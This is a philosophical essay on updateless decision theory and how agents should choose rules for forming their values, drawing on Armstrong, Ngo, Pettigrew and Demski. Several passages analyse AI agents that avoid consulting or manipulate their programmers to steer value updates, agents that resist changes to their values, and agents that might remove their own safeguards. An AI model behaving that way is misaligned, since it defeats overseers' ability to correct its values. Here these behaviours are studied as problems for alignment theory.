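If the agent has no idea what the programmers will say, asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, because it will bake one cake or kill three people depending on the answer, and either result will be right by the values it then has. Not asking is worth only 1.5, because it will kill three people while still only half convinced that deaths are good. So it asks. But if it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. If its options had been three cakes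 or one death, it would have wanted to hear "cake" enough to scheme for that answer.

To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. An agent that knows its programmers will say "cake" must therefore already value only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking them.

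That condition turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is the easy one, though it will find out before it acts. It will then choose the easy one, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the good thing is the hard one. If it listens, it will end up making one of the right thing, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Listening would have left cakes and deaths at 50% each, so the agent can avoid the source without breaking the condition. Armstrong therefore requires the averages to match given any fact h that the agent might learn:

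E[Pr(u is correct | h, a)] = Pr(u is correct | h), for every utility function u, act a and fact h.

He admits that nobody knows how to design an agent that meets this requirement, and that it may be too strong to be useful. The requirement would also leave most of the choice of V open. For example, an agent that is certain from the start that only deaths matter, and never changes its mind, meets it.

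Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, the designers subtract the utility it expects under v and add the utility it would have expected if it had kept u. Suppose the agent would have expected 5 under u and now expects 10 under v. The adjustment is −10 + 5, so it expects 5 either way and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. It fully pursues u until the change and v afterwards.

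Such an agent, however, never plans for the change. If it can gain 5 now or 6 later, as measured by u, it will wait for the 6, even when it knows it will have switched to v by then and will no longer want it. The design suits a machine whose programmers decide when and how its values change. But someone choosing how their own values will form needs to prefer some changes to others, and this agent has no such preferences.

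### Preferences about one's own values

In the version Ngo settled on, the agent reasons from its earlier preferences, U′, as well as its earlier beliefs. U′ includes preferences about how its values should develop. The agent then picks the policy and the value-forming rule that together best satisfy U′. It can no longer do well just by adopting values that are easier to satisfy, because it judges the rule by preferences that the rule didn't produce.

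Ngo found it "kinda wacky" that an earlier agent could tell a later one to change its utility function, but he wasn't sure this was any stranger than telling it to change its policy. Everyone acquires their values through some process, and in this scheme the agent has some say over that process.

But an agent that judges by its earlier preferences may refuse to learn. Armstrong shows this with a simpler version of the cake example, in which the agent judges its later acts by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks, it will end up with either one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it gets 1.5 for certain, so it doesn't ask, even though it has no idea what the answer would be. It expects its later self to act on values it doesn't yet share, and counts this as a loss. Armstrong concludes that agents built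 this way will generally resist changes to their values.

In Ngo's scheme, the same reasoning can make V redundant. Suppose U′ concerns only what happens in the world, such as how many lollipops there are, and not how values form. Then the agent can't do better than choosing the rule that always returns U′. A later self with those values will use everything it has learned to get what the earlier agent wanted, and a self with different values could at best do equally well. The agent would still learn facts but would never come to want anything new for its own sake, so the scheme would amount to ordinary updateless choice with fixed values.

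One exception arises when other people respond to what the agent values. Thieves might leave Alice alone if they could see that she enjoyed revenge. In that case, an earlier Alice who cared only about her property could have reason to choose a rule that made her enjoy revenge. Armstrong likewise notes that others can penalise an agent for having or lacking particular motives.

Otherwise, V matters only if U′ includes preferences about the agent's own values, and the result depends heavily on those preferences. The table below uses the original lollipop example, in which the easy good yields 10 and the hard good yields 1. Each lollipop or paperclip is worth one point.

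| What the earlier preferences count | Let reflection run; make what you love | Let reflection run; make what is easy | Adopt a love of whatever is easy; make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lollipop and paperclip | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Only goods that their maker loves | 5.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only goods that their maker came to love by its own reflection | 5.5 | 5 | 0 |

If the agent's earlier preferences count every lollipop and paperclip, the agent should make whichever is easier, whatever it loves. Counting only goods that their maker loves seems to show more respect for the agent's later selves, but then the surest way to have the agent love what it makes is to change what it loves. Ngo's withdrawn version had the same fault. Letting reflection run is best only if the earlier preferences also distinguish between ways of coming to love something.

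Anyone who wants their reflection to matter therefore needs some view beforehand about which ways of changing their mind are acceptable. Carlsmith's altruist has the same problem with the novel.

Ines should throw the card away only if she has a fairly strong preference for following her own reflection. By her original scores, splitting the money is worth 25 points more than acting on whatever she ends up believing, so she would have to give more than 25 extra points to acting on convictions she has reached by reading and thinking. Her more ambitious instruction, to weigh the two essays equally, might spare her the choice, since it would lead her to split the money and to believe in doing so. But it would earn the extra points only if she regarded a conviction shaped by that instruction as her own.

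Ngo remarked that his proposal moved updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory, and he expected P and V to be inseparable in practice. The scheme mainly made him suspicious of the whole idea of going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments, and he did not conclude that the scheme was useful. He later compared a commitment to a part of the agent that keeps its vote but stops learning.

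### Is the rule just one more source of observations?

A sceptic in the same discussion thought that Ngo's construction added nothing to the theory. An agent could simply want as much as possible of a quantity U, without knowing what U consists of. Things like dogs and apples would then be means of getting U, and the agent might learn that dogs provide a lot of it. Ngo replied that nobody can observe U, so the agent needs a way to revise its beliefs about U, which V provides. The sceptic suggested treating V's output as another observation, like a number that appears in the corner of the agent's eye, so that ordinary updateless theory would cover it unchanged.

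Ngo objected that people have no such number to look at, and that they can infer what they value from their experience only if they already have a method for doing so. The sceptic agreed and said that this was the point, because once someone has chosen a method, the rest is ordinary updateless choice.

The sceptic is right about what happens after the agent chooses V, but an agent that wants a policy for forming its values is still making that choice. If it treats V's output as an observation, it assumes that V is a good guide, just as someone who reads a thermometer assumes that it measures temperature. Ines can check a value-forming rule only against the values she already has, whereas she could check a thermometer against other thermometers.

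The two also disagreed about how an agent should act when it is unsure what it values. The sceptic thought that the behaviour of an agent which maximised an unknown U would be dictated by any possibility in which it cared a great deal about something easy to do. The worry resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that each stacked pebble is worth a million lollipops. Stacking a pebble then has an expected value of 1,000 lollipops, so the agent will spend its life stacking pebbles.

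Ngo was willing to accept some bargains of this sort, including the one with the lollipop-lover, but not all of them. He thought it would be "nuts to agree" if someone who wanted as much pain as possible asked for all his resources on the grounds that pain is easier to create than pleasure. The sceptic answered that an agent which purely maximises expected value will take every such bet if it has the relevant beliefs. Declaring that it will never have those beliefs only moves the problem to how it forms beliefs.

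Ngo's final version offers a reason to refuse the pain-lover. If U′ gives pain no positive value, a policy of creating pain in worlds where it is easy to produce scores badly, even if some possible later self would be delighted. But this reason depends on U′. An agent whose earlier preferences gave some weight to whatever it might come to love would have to decide how much weight to give pain, and it would be back to setting exchange rates.

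The sceptic's deeper objection was that the scheme misdescribes how values form. It fits an agent whose values are already fixed and only need to be identified, but people build up their values slowly, while their concepts and ways of planning also change. Defining V as something general, such as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", would make it seem less rigid, but the values would then form inside the copy, through a process the theory doesn't describe. Ines could state a rule for her two essays because she knew roughly how each would affect her. If her rule were "think about ethics for ten years", she would be choosing it without knowing what it would lead her to value.

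## Whose values judge the policy, and why would a later self keep to it?

People make choices like this outside ethics too. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know beforehand what being a parent is like, and may care about different things afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have known without having it and also changes who you are. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches you what it tastes like but leaves you much the same person. Getting divorced or going into therapy, like having a child, may change what you value.

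Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains why Paul thinks these choices are a problem for expected utility theory. To work out the expected utility of becoming a parent, you need to know how good it would be, and you can't know that until you are one. Your values may also change when you become a parent, and the theory doesn't specify whether to use the old ones or the new ones. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks the theory can at least handle the first problem. You can treat your future utilities as uncertain and estimate them from statistics and other parents' reports. Ines would be doing this if she asked earlier readers of the two essays what they came to believe. Their reports would help her estimate her later values, but she would still have to decide whether to judge her policy by those values or by the ones she has now.

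### Which values should judge?

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) examines several answers. In his main example, Aneri can train as a police officer or work for her local council as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than making her own decisions, so conservation would suit her better. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. After some years in the police, she would probably care much more about conformity, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

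One answer is that Aneri's values never really change. Suppose you like lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. If a friend asks on Monday what to bring you on Friday, you should say chocolate, because all week you want something that tastes good, even though your tastes change. For Aneri, the natural candidate for such a constant want is getting whatever she prefers at the time. We would then judge each moment of her life by how well it satisfies the preferences she has at that moment.

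On this view, Aneri must join the police, and anyone choosing a value-forming policy should acquire whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Ngo withdrew a version of his scheme that had the same fault. Pettigrew doubts that people really value something if they would give it up whenever doing so brought more satisfaction later. He also describes a woman who badly wants to have written a novel but will stop caring about it as soon as it is finished. She will never have what she wants while she wants it, yet writing the book doesn't seem irrational.

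Another answer is to judge the policy by the values you would like to have, which is close to what the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He should spend time with a friend who has the balance right and let her influence him. Similarly, Ines could ask what sort of person she wants to become and choose the value-forming rule that would make her that sort of person. Ngo's final version, which includes earlier preferences about how values should form, also takes this approach.

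But wishes about one's values can change along with the values. If Ines accepts the welfare essay, she will probably also be glad that she cares only about welfare, and if she accepts the promise essay, glad that she keeps promises. She could appeal to her wishes about those wishes, but they might change too. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-level wish should take priority. If Giang's values clash with his wish to have different ones, he could remove the clash by learning to be content with his seriousness.

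A third possibility is that there are facts about how valuable things are, and that people's values are their opinions about those facts. How much someone values an act is then an average over the candidates for the true utility function:

U(a) = Σ P(u is the true utility function) × u(a), summed over all candidates u.

Suppose Ines thinks the welfare essay and the promise essay are equally likely to be right, and scores the uses of the bequest as follows.

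| Use of the $100,000 | If the welfare essay is right | If the promise essay is right | Value to Ines now |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on nets | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| All on the organ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Split | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The last column contains the scores she gave before she read anything, and each is now an average of two possibilities. Suppose also that reading leads her to accept the right essay with probability r, whichever one that is. If she follows her convictions, she scores 100 when they are right and an average of 10 when they are wrong, so the policy is worth 100r + 10(1 − r). When the order of the pile decides what she believes, r is one half and the policy is worth 55, as before. Whose values should judge the policy now depends on how reliable her reflection is, since following her convictions beats splitting the money only if r is above seven ninths, or about 78%.

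Ines shouldn't adopt an opinion now just because she expects to hold it later, even if her later self will know more. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space. He has no reason to believe it now. Similarly, Ines shouldn't adopt the welfare essay's view just because she finds it on top of the pile.

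How much she should learn from another self depends on how reliable that self's opinions are. Pettigrew illustrates this with a case from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people consider a claim. Nine of them always agree and are always right, and each person is equally likely to be the odd one out. You conclude that the claim is true, so you are 90% confident in it. If you then ask one of the others at random, your confidence should drop to 50% if they say the claim is false and rise to 100% if they say it is true. Pettigrew notes that the other nine could be your own future selves. A map that showed Ines what she would conclude on other branches could be useful evidence, but only if her conclusions tended to be right.

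Pettigrew rejects this answer because it requires too many facts. Most people would agree that the end of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but this answer also requires a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better. If there are no such facts about Ines's choice, there is nothing for r to measure.

### A committee of selves

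Pettigrew himself proposes treating a person as a group. Aneri's past, present and future selves have different values, and her present self decides for all of them. For each course her life might take, she should average the utilities that her selves in that life give to it, perhaps giving some selves more weight than others. She should then weight these averages by how likely she now thinks each course is.

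Suppose Aneri's present self values the police job at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, her later self will value that job at 10, and if she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. Suppose also that her present self has weight α, her later self has weight 1 − α, and her past selves don't count. Then joining the police scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

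The middle columns of the table can now stand for the preferences of Ines's two possible later selves, with no assumption that either is right. Suppose her present self has weight 0.6 and whichever later self she becomes has weight 0.4. If the welfare essay is on top, spending everything on nets scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76, and splitting the money scores 80. If the promise essay is on top, the organ scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70, and splitting again scores 80. Splitting scores higher in both cases, so she should write her card.

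This depends on measuring all the selves on one scale. If we score the welfare-minded Ines out of 1,000 instead of 100, buying only nets scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 436, and splitting the money scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 800 = 368. The best policy is then to buy only nets if the welfare essay is on top, and to split the money otherwise.

Adding a constant to one self's scores can also change the verdict if the policy determines which self will exist. On the original scale, with the welfare essay on top, a rule of giving both essays equal weight would lead Ines to keep her present values and split the money, which scores 80. Becoming the welfare-minded Ines and buying nets scores 76. If we add 20 points to every score the welfare-minded Ines gives, buying nets rises to 84 and beats the equal-weight rule. The extra points don't affect whether the welfare-minded Ines should buy nets or split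 the money, since both options gain equally, but they do favor rules that would lead Ines to become welfare-minded.

Pettigrew uses gambles to put numbers on one self's preferences. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If you would be equally happy with a trip to Italy or with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the trip is worth 7.5. This doesn't determine how one self's scale compares with another's. If every self's worst outcome were set at 0 and its best at 1, someone who kept imagining worse and worse tortures would raise the value of everything he ranks above them, including his lemon ice cream.

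Pettigrew suggests comparing differences instead. Aneri, now in the police, might judge that she likes life as an officer more than she used to, and that the increase equals what having chocolate ice cream rather than vanilla would once have added to that life. Two judgements of this kind are enough to put her earlier and later utilities on the same scale. However, Ines would have to make the comparison before becoming either of her later selves, and Paul denies that people can imagine being a transformed self well enough to do that.

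Randell also argues that gambles can't measure the value of some transformative experiences, because the risk is part of what makes them valuable. Mountaineers would value a climb differently if nothing could go wrong. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and if she stays committed, she can be proud partly because she might not have. The gamble method assumes that a chance of an outcome matters only because the outcome might happen, so it gets the value of these experiences wrong. It would also get the value of Ines's reflection wrong if she would be proud of having exposed her convictions to arguments that might have overturned them.

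Even with an agreed scale, somebody has to choose the weights. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post summarising his view, Pettigrew says that the duties people owe to their other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room". Ines has to set the weights before she reads the essays, so she has to use the values she has now.

### Why would the later self comply?

Pettigrew's contrast between beliefs and values bears on whether Ines should keep to her card. If you are deciding for a group whose members want the same things but have different beliefs, you could ask for everyone's opinion, learn what you can, and act on your own revised beliefs. The others might think you had made a mistake, but they could not call you unfair, because all of you were trying to get at the truth. If the members want different things and you act only on your own values, they can complain that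 you ignored theirs.

The person who owes Omega $100 may refuse to pay, but her aim is the same before and after the coin toss. In contrast, once Ines has read the essays, following her card means serving an aim she doesn't share.

The surest remedy is to leave the later self nothing to decide. Ines could send $20,000 to the church and the rest to the net charity before opening either essay. Pettigrew's Fernando can similarly sign up to have his pension scheme give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires, a decision he can't reverse. He wants this now, but he knows in retirement he will want the money to go to his children.

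Such arrangements bind acts much better than values. A pension scheme cannot make Ines give two essays equal weight. She might ask a friend to print them in alternating paragraphs, so that neither comes first, but she could not be sure that she would then weigh them equally. Binding also gives the later self no reason to comply. Fernando at seventy may see the agreement only as an obstacle, and if a lawyer found a way out, he would take it.

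If Pettigrew's committee includes past selves, it gives a later self a reason to keep to the policy. His post suggests that people may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put them where they are. Someone who lived frugally for ten years so that she could stop work later and study philosophy may have a claim on how her later self uses the time. Ines gave up nothing by writing on a card, so her claim on her later self is weaker.

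Once Ines has read the welfare essay, she scores nets at 100 and the split at 80, while her earlier self scored them at 60 and 80. Splitting wins only if her earlier self has more than half the weight. On the other branch, the organ scores 100 now and scored 50 before, so splitting wins if her earlier self has more than 40%. She chose the card with a weight of 0.6 on her earlier self and 0.4 on her later self, and if those weights stayed the same, she would keep to it on both branches. But Pettigrew allows the deciding self to give its own values a bit more weight than those of other selves. If Ines gave her earlier self 0.6 because it was her present self at the time, the weights may reverse after she has read the welfare essay. In that case nets win by 84 to 80, and she ignores the card.

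### Caring about selves that never existed

Ines might also keep to the card because of what happens on the branch she is not on. Suppose both later versions of her decide such things so similarly that either both will keep to the card or both will ignore it. If both ignore it, all the money goes to nets on one branch and to the organ on the other. The welfare-minded Ines scores these outcomes at 100 and 0, an average of 50. If both keep to the card, she scores both outcomes at 80. The promise-minded Ines averages 60 if both ignore the card and 80 if both keep to it. So even by her own later values, each prefers that both keep to it.

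This reason works for the welfare-minded Ines only if her values are nosy, meaning that she cares how many nets there are in a world where she read the other essay first. She must also keep giving that world a probability of one half, even though she knows which essay was on top. So the reason works only for someone who is already updateless, or willing to be.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) compares updateless choice to utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves. A utilitarian will give up $10 if someone else gains more from it, and an updateless agent will do the same for a self on another branch. Pettigrew's smaller committee includes only the selves from a single course of life, so the promise-minded Ines has no vote on the branch where the welfare essay came first.

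Many people care about their own welfare, where they actually are, and not about the welfare of selves they might have been. Philosophers call such values indexical, after words like "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. The updateless rule can't represent these values, because its utility function scores a whole world, and a description of everything that happens in a world doesn't specify which person in it is you.

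Suppose a machine will copy you overnight, and the two copies will wake up in a red room and a blue room. The one in the red room can press a button that costs it $10 and gives the other $100. Before you fall asleep, you want the one in the red room to press it. You then wake up in the red room. You always knew that someone would wake up there, so you have learned that it is you, but nothing new about the world as a whole. If you want money for yourself, you no longer want to press the button, but if your utility function is over whole worlds, you still do.

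In forum comments, Wei Dai suggested that updateless advice in cases such as Bomb and the counterfactual mugging looks bizarre to many people because people seem to have indexical values, which the form of the utility function assumes away. Dai said that this assumption was implicit and not wholly intentional, and that it is unclear how to drop it without losing what is attractive about updatelessness. Dai therefore thinks the critics have a point about humans, but is unsure whether indexical values are justified, and thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in AI systems.

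A wish to live by one's own convictions is indexical too. "My convictions" refers to views about welfare on one branch and about promises on the other. Ines could replace the wish with one that every version of her live by its own convictions, which a utility function over worlds can represent. But she would then care about the integrity of a woman with opposite views in a world that never came about, which may not be what she wanted.

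### Would an updateless agent keep its own decision rule?

It is easier to say whether an agent will stick to its policy if its aim stays the same. Demski and colleagues study when an agent that could rewrite itself would leave its later decisions alone. They say that an earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage if the earlier one doesn't prefer to modify the later one. When each stage trusts those that follow, they say that the agent's properties "tile". They are interested in AI systems that might otherwise remove their own safeguards, but they treat the question as a general one about rationality. An agent is in a sense inconsistent if its decision theory recommends switching to another theory, and they note that causal decision theory does so in some cases.

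In the model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to respond in a certain way to certain later observations. Each such act has an imitation that looks the same from outside without binding the agent. For example, a robot might only pretend to rewire its circuits. The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that uses self-modification, another produces the same behavior without it. The two policies therefore have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

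Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one step has no later decision left to trust. They also think it unrealistic for a powerful agent to settle its response to every observation in one computation. So they turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses its response to each observation separately and may not know what it will choose later. Here they must also assume that the agent doesn't get stuck because its separate choices fail to coordinate. Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses, taken singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's. They admit that this nearly assumes the result, since the agent trusts its decisions only because the theorem assumes that it thinks they are good.

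Their main theorem gives the agent something to reason about. It has five assumptions:

- A self-modifying act changes the response to only one other observation, and can't force further self-modification.
- Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as performing the harmless imitation and then making that response anyway.
- The agent expects that a later choice of the best option will turn out at least as well as the best option it could name now.
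- What looks best to the agent later, considered alone, is also its part of the best combination of present and later acts.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, though not what it will do.

In the proof, the second assumption implies that a self-modifying act is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act now and some response later. The third and fourth imply that the agent expects to do at least as well if it acts well now and lets its later self choose by the same rule. The fifth implies that the agent knows its later self will choose by that rule, so it gains nothing by modifying itself to force the response.

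Demski and colleagues call these results mathematical sketches and point out that the third assumption is strong. It is like assuming you know how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent must also reason about its own probabilities in ways that no practical method yet supports.

All the theorems use a single utility function, which is a more basic limit for an agent that expects its values to change. They show that, on the stated assumptions, an updateless agent with a fixed aim doesn't need to bind itself, but not that the welfare-minded Ines will keep a promise she made when she wanted something else. The assumption that only outward behaviour matters also excludes anyone who cares which values they hold and not just how they act. In Ngo's scheme, caring about the values themselves is usually the only reason to choose a value-forming rule as well as a policy.

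There may be a problem even when the aim stays fixed. Demski knew of no such theorem for updateless decision theory when he wrote *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, and one commenter on the essay thought the conjecture was probably false. An updateless agent takes account of everything its decision is correlated with, such as the choices of other agents who think as it does. But an earlier decision and a later one may be correlated with different things. The earlier agent would then not want the later one to be swayed by correlations that the earlier decision doesn't share.

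For example, suppose Ines's values never change, and she decides in the morning how to divide the bequest. In the evening, with the money in front of her, she expects a hundred other trustees in the same position to decide as she does. She may then choose as though she were dividing a hundred bequests. Her decision in the morning had no such connection with theirs, so she would have preferred to make it final at that point.

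Demski replied that theorems of this kind always depend on assumptions, so the question is under what conditions an agent will keep its rule. He thought he could rule out the case by assuming that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He called this a big assumption but expected to need one like it, because the results already require that the world respond to an agent's policy and not to how the agent computes it.

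The commenter agreed that the assumption would be enough, but would not rely on it in practice. In the commenter's example, a person might either program an early AI system to take a certain action or leave the decision to the superintelligence that the system becomes a thousand years later. The person's decision would probably correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski answered that he regards the theorems as sanity checks, which show that a decision theory behaves well in easy cases. One then has to see whether it behaves at least reasonably in the others.

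Long reflection is one of the harder cases because people reflect in order to think differently afterwards. The more they succeed, the less their later decisions will have in common with their original choice of policy.

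## Does an agent that never updates still learn what it values?

An agent that chooses its policy before reflecting, and keeps judging it by the same prior, may seem unable to learn what it values. Demski (2025) raises this worry about AI in *Geometric UDT*. Someone might conclude that a superintelligence should be updateless, because an agent that updates would have reasons to rewrite its own decision rule. They might also think human values are too hard to write down, so the superintelligence must learn them from people, perhaps just by believing what people say they want. But learning sounds like updating on evidence, which an updateless agent never does.

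### Learning by following a policy

In Demski's example, the designers have narrowed human values down to two hypotheses, each with a probability of one half. In rainbow-world, humans value rainbows, so filling the universe with them is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, humans value puppies. Puppies are harder to make, so filling the universe with them is worth 90, and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. The machine will be able to tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

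| Policy | In rainbow-world | In puppy-world | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Make the opposite of what humans value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless agent picks the first policy. When it sees that humans value puppies, it makes puppies, just as an agent that conditions on the evidence would. The evidence is worth 45 points to it, because without it, the agent could do no better than make rainbows and average 50.

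cousin_it, a forum contributor whose discussions with Demski inspired the essay, had made a similar point using two envelopes. One contains $100 and the other costs whoever opens it $10,000, and only a long computation will reveal which is which. An updateless agent that wants money will run the computation if it has time. Otherwise it will leave both envelopes closed, since opening one at random loses $4,950 on average. Neither case seems to require updating.

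A more general result also gives reason to expect agents to gain by learning what they value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under broad conditions, free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart for agents who are uncertain about their values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. After some thought, they notice different ways to divide it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so one division gives both what they want.

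London and Mohseni model this kind of thinking as splitting an act A into two more specific acts. If these turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability of the first given A, they require that

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂],

where U₀(A) is what A seems to be worth now. The agent must not expect further thought to raise or lower the value of A on average. It must also think it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ. Suppose an act seems to be worth 80, and the agent expects one version to turn out worth 90 and the other 70, with q equal to one half. The average is still 80, but the agent can choose the version worth 90.

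Later values can meet this averaging condition without being better founded. Ines's scores after reading her essays meet it, because her present scores are averages of them. Whichever essay persuades her, she will rate her favourite use of the money at 100, so reading looks better than splitting the money when judged by her later scores. Yet if the order of the pile decides what persuades her, following her convictions is worth only 55. London and Mohseni set such cases aside because they model people who make their existing commitments more precise, not people whose preferences are transformed.

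The machine in Demski's example makes correct observations about human values, so it doesn't have Ines's problem, but it may still ignore those observations.

### When values extend to other worlds

The score of 95 depends on each hypothesis counting only what happens in its own world. But someone who values puppies might also want puppies to exist in a world where people value rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and credits a contributor called Diffractor with discovering and naming the problem. In the second version of the example, both hypotheses are nosy, and each counts both worlds equally.

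| Policy | If rainbows are the true value | If puppies are the true value | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make the opposite of what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless agent now always makes rainbows. It can see that humans value puppies, but its policy doesn't depend on that observation. The evidence is worthless to the agent because doing the opposite of what humans value scores as well as doing what they value. Either policy fills one world with rainbows and the other with puppies.

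In puppy-world, the updateless agent makes rainbows even though the rainbow hypothesis is false there. Making rainbows adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 to a policy's score, because rainbows made there also have value under the rainbow hypothesis, while making puppies adds only 0.5 × 90 = 45. An agent that conditions would drop the rainbow hypothesis as soon as it saw that the hypothesis was false, but the updateless agent keeps giving it half the weight.

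With these numbers, the rainbow hypothesis has to be very nosy to have this effect. If, under that hypothesis, rainbows in puppy-world were worth a fraction n of what they are worth in rainbow-world, they would add 50n to the expected value, and the agent would make puppies as long as n was below 0.9. A broader prior makes the problem worse. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely hypotheses. Under the true one, puppies are worth 90, but only in its own world. Under ten of the false ones, rainbows are worth 100 in the hypothesis's own world and a fifth as much in other worlds. In puppy-world, puppies then add 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, while rainbows add 10 × 0.01 × 100 × 0.2 = 2. The agent makes rainbows, even though none of the ten hypotheses is especially nosy.

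In an earlier forum discussion, Demski mentioned a possible limit on this effect. If each hypothesis has a fixed amount of concern to spread over the possible worlds, then concern for other worlds leaves less for its own. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose the rainbow hypothesis divides its concern equally between the worlds, while the puppy hypothesis assigns all of its concern to puppy-world. Rainbows in puppy-world then add 25 and puppies add 45, so the agent learns and makes puppies there. But if the puppy hypothesis also divides its concern equally, puppies add only 22.5, and the agent makes rainbows instead.

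Nosy values could also make Ines's reading pointless, however reliable it was. Suppose the essay that persuades her is always the right one. If each hypothesis counts only the world where it is true, following her convictions scores 100 and splitting the money scores 80. If both hypotheses count both worlds equally, following her convictions scores (100 + 0) / 2 + (20 + 100) / 2 = 110, while splitting the money in both worlds scores 160. Splitting the money would then be best even after she learned for certain which essay was right.

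### How could a value depend on another world?

The updateless rule's utility function scores one whole world at a time, and Demski describes each world as a list of propositions, each true or false. A function that values puppies might check every location and count the puppies. To represent uncertainty about values, he uses a single function that first checks what humans value in the world it is scoring, then counts either rainbows or puppies. This function counts puppies only in puppy-world, so it is hard to see how it could be nosy.

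However, some facts about puppy-world also provide information about rainbow-world. For example, somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and the lack of puppies in that simulation could lower puppy-world's score. Mathematical facts are harder to exclude, because if mathematical propositions are true or false, some of them describe rainbow-world, or something close to it, including what the machine does there. Demski calls such facts "windows to other worlds", and they don't require the other worlds to exist. For instance, the Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Someone who cares about the patterns it would produce, even if nobody ever runs it, has nosy values.

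An agent whose values aren't nosy can still have a practical reason to care about another world. Omega might simulate rainbow-world and then create or destroy puppies in puppy-world depending on what the machine did in the simulation. This resembles the counterfactual mugging.

It is less clear that people have nosy values. cousin_it gave the example of an AI that values paperclips "even in the world where I value staples", and couldn't see how that made sense. Someone in the earlier discussion expressed the same doubt with a story about Zeus. Suppose Zeus tells you that cows have feelings, and you conclude that eating them is wrong, and would still have been wrong if Zeus had told you they were unfeeling. This sounds irrational if Zeus is always right. It would be sensible if you had heard it from a machine that might have a glitch, since a false report wouldn't change what cows feel, but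 then ordinary uncertainty about cows is enough to explain your view.

Many apparently nosy values may be of this kind, but probably not all. Another participant imagined looking into a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good, and hoping that a cosmic ray would reverse the values of an agent there. People who condemn torture rarely make an exception for worlds where they would have approved of it. One reader objected to Demski's term "nice neighbors" for hypotheses that aren't nosy, arguing that such neighbors wouldn't mind if everyone around them was being tortured.

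Tastes seem different, since someone who likes chocolate doesn't have to want it for a version of themselves who prefers vanilla. A person's values may therefore be partly nosy and partly not. Demski rejects the simplest fix, assigning zero probability to all nosy hypotheses, because some of them may be true of humans.

### Uncertain values or mixed values?

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the agent was right to make rainbows. On the stated assumptions, what is valuable doesn't depend on which world the agent is in under either hypothesis, so the agent has no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that this seems wrong because people also want something the example leaves out, which is to follow a good process for settling whether rainbows or puppies matter. On this view, a correctly built AI would follow that process too, instead of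 averaging over answers.

Demski replied that "50% rainbows and 50% puppies" can mean two things. It might mean that people want some of each, in which case he agreed that the machine should make rainbows. Or it might express uncertainty about which of the two they really want. In that case, he thought the machine should satisfy their true values, which may differ from any values that people can state well enough to build into a machine.

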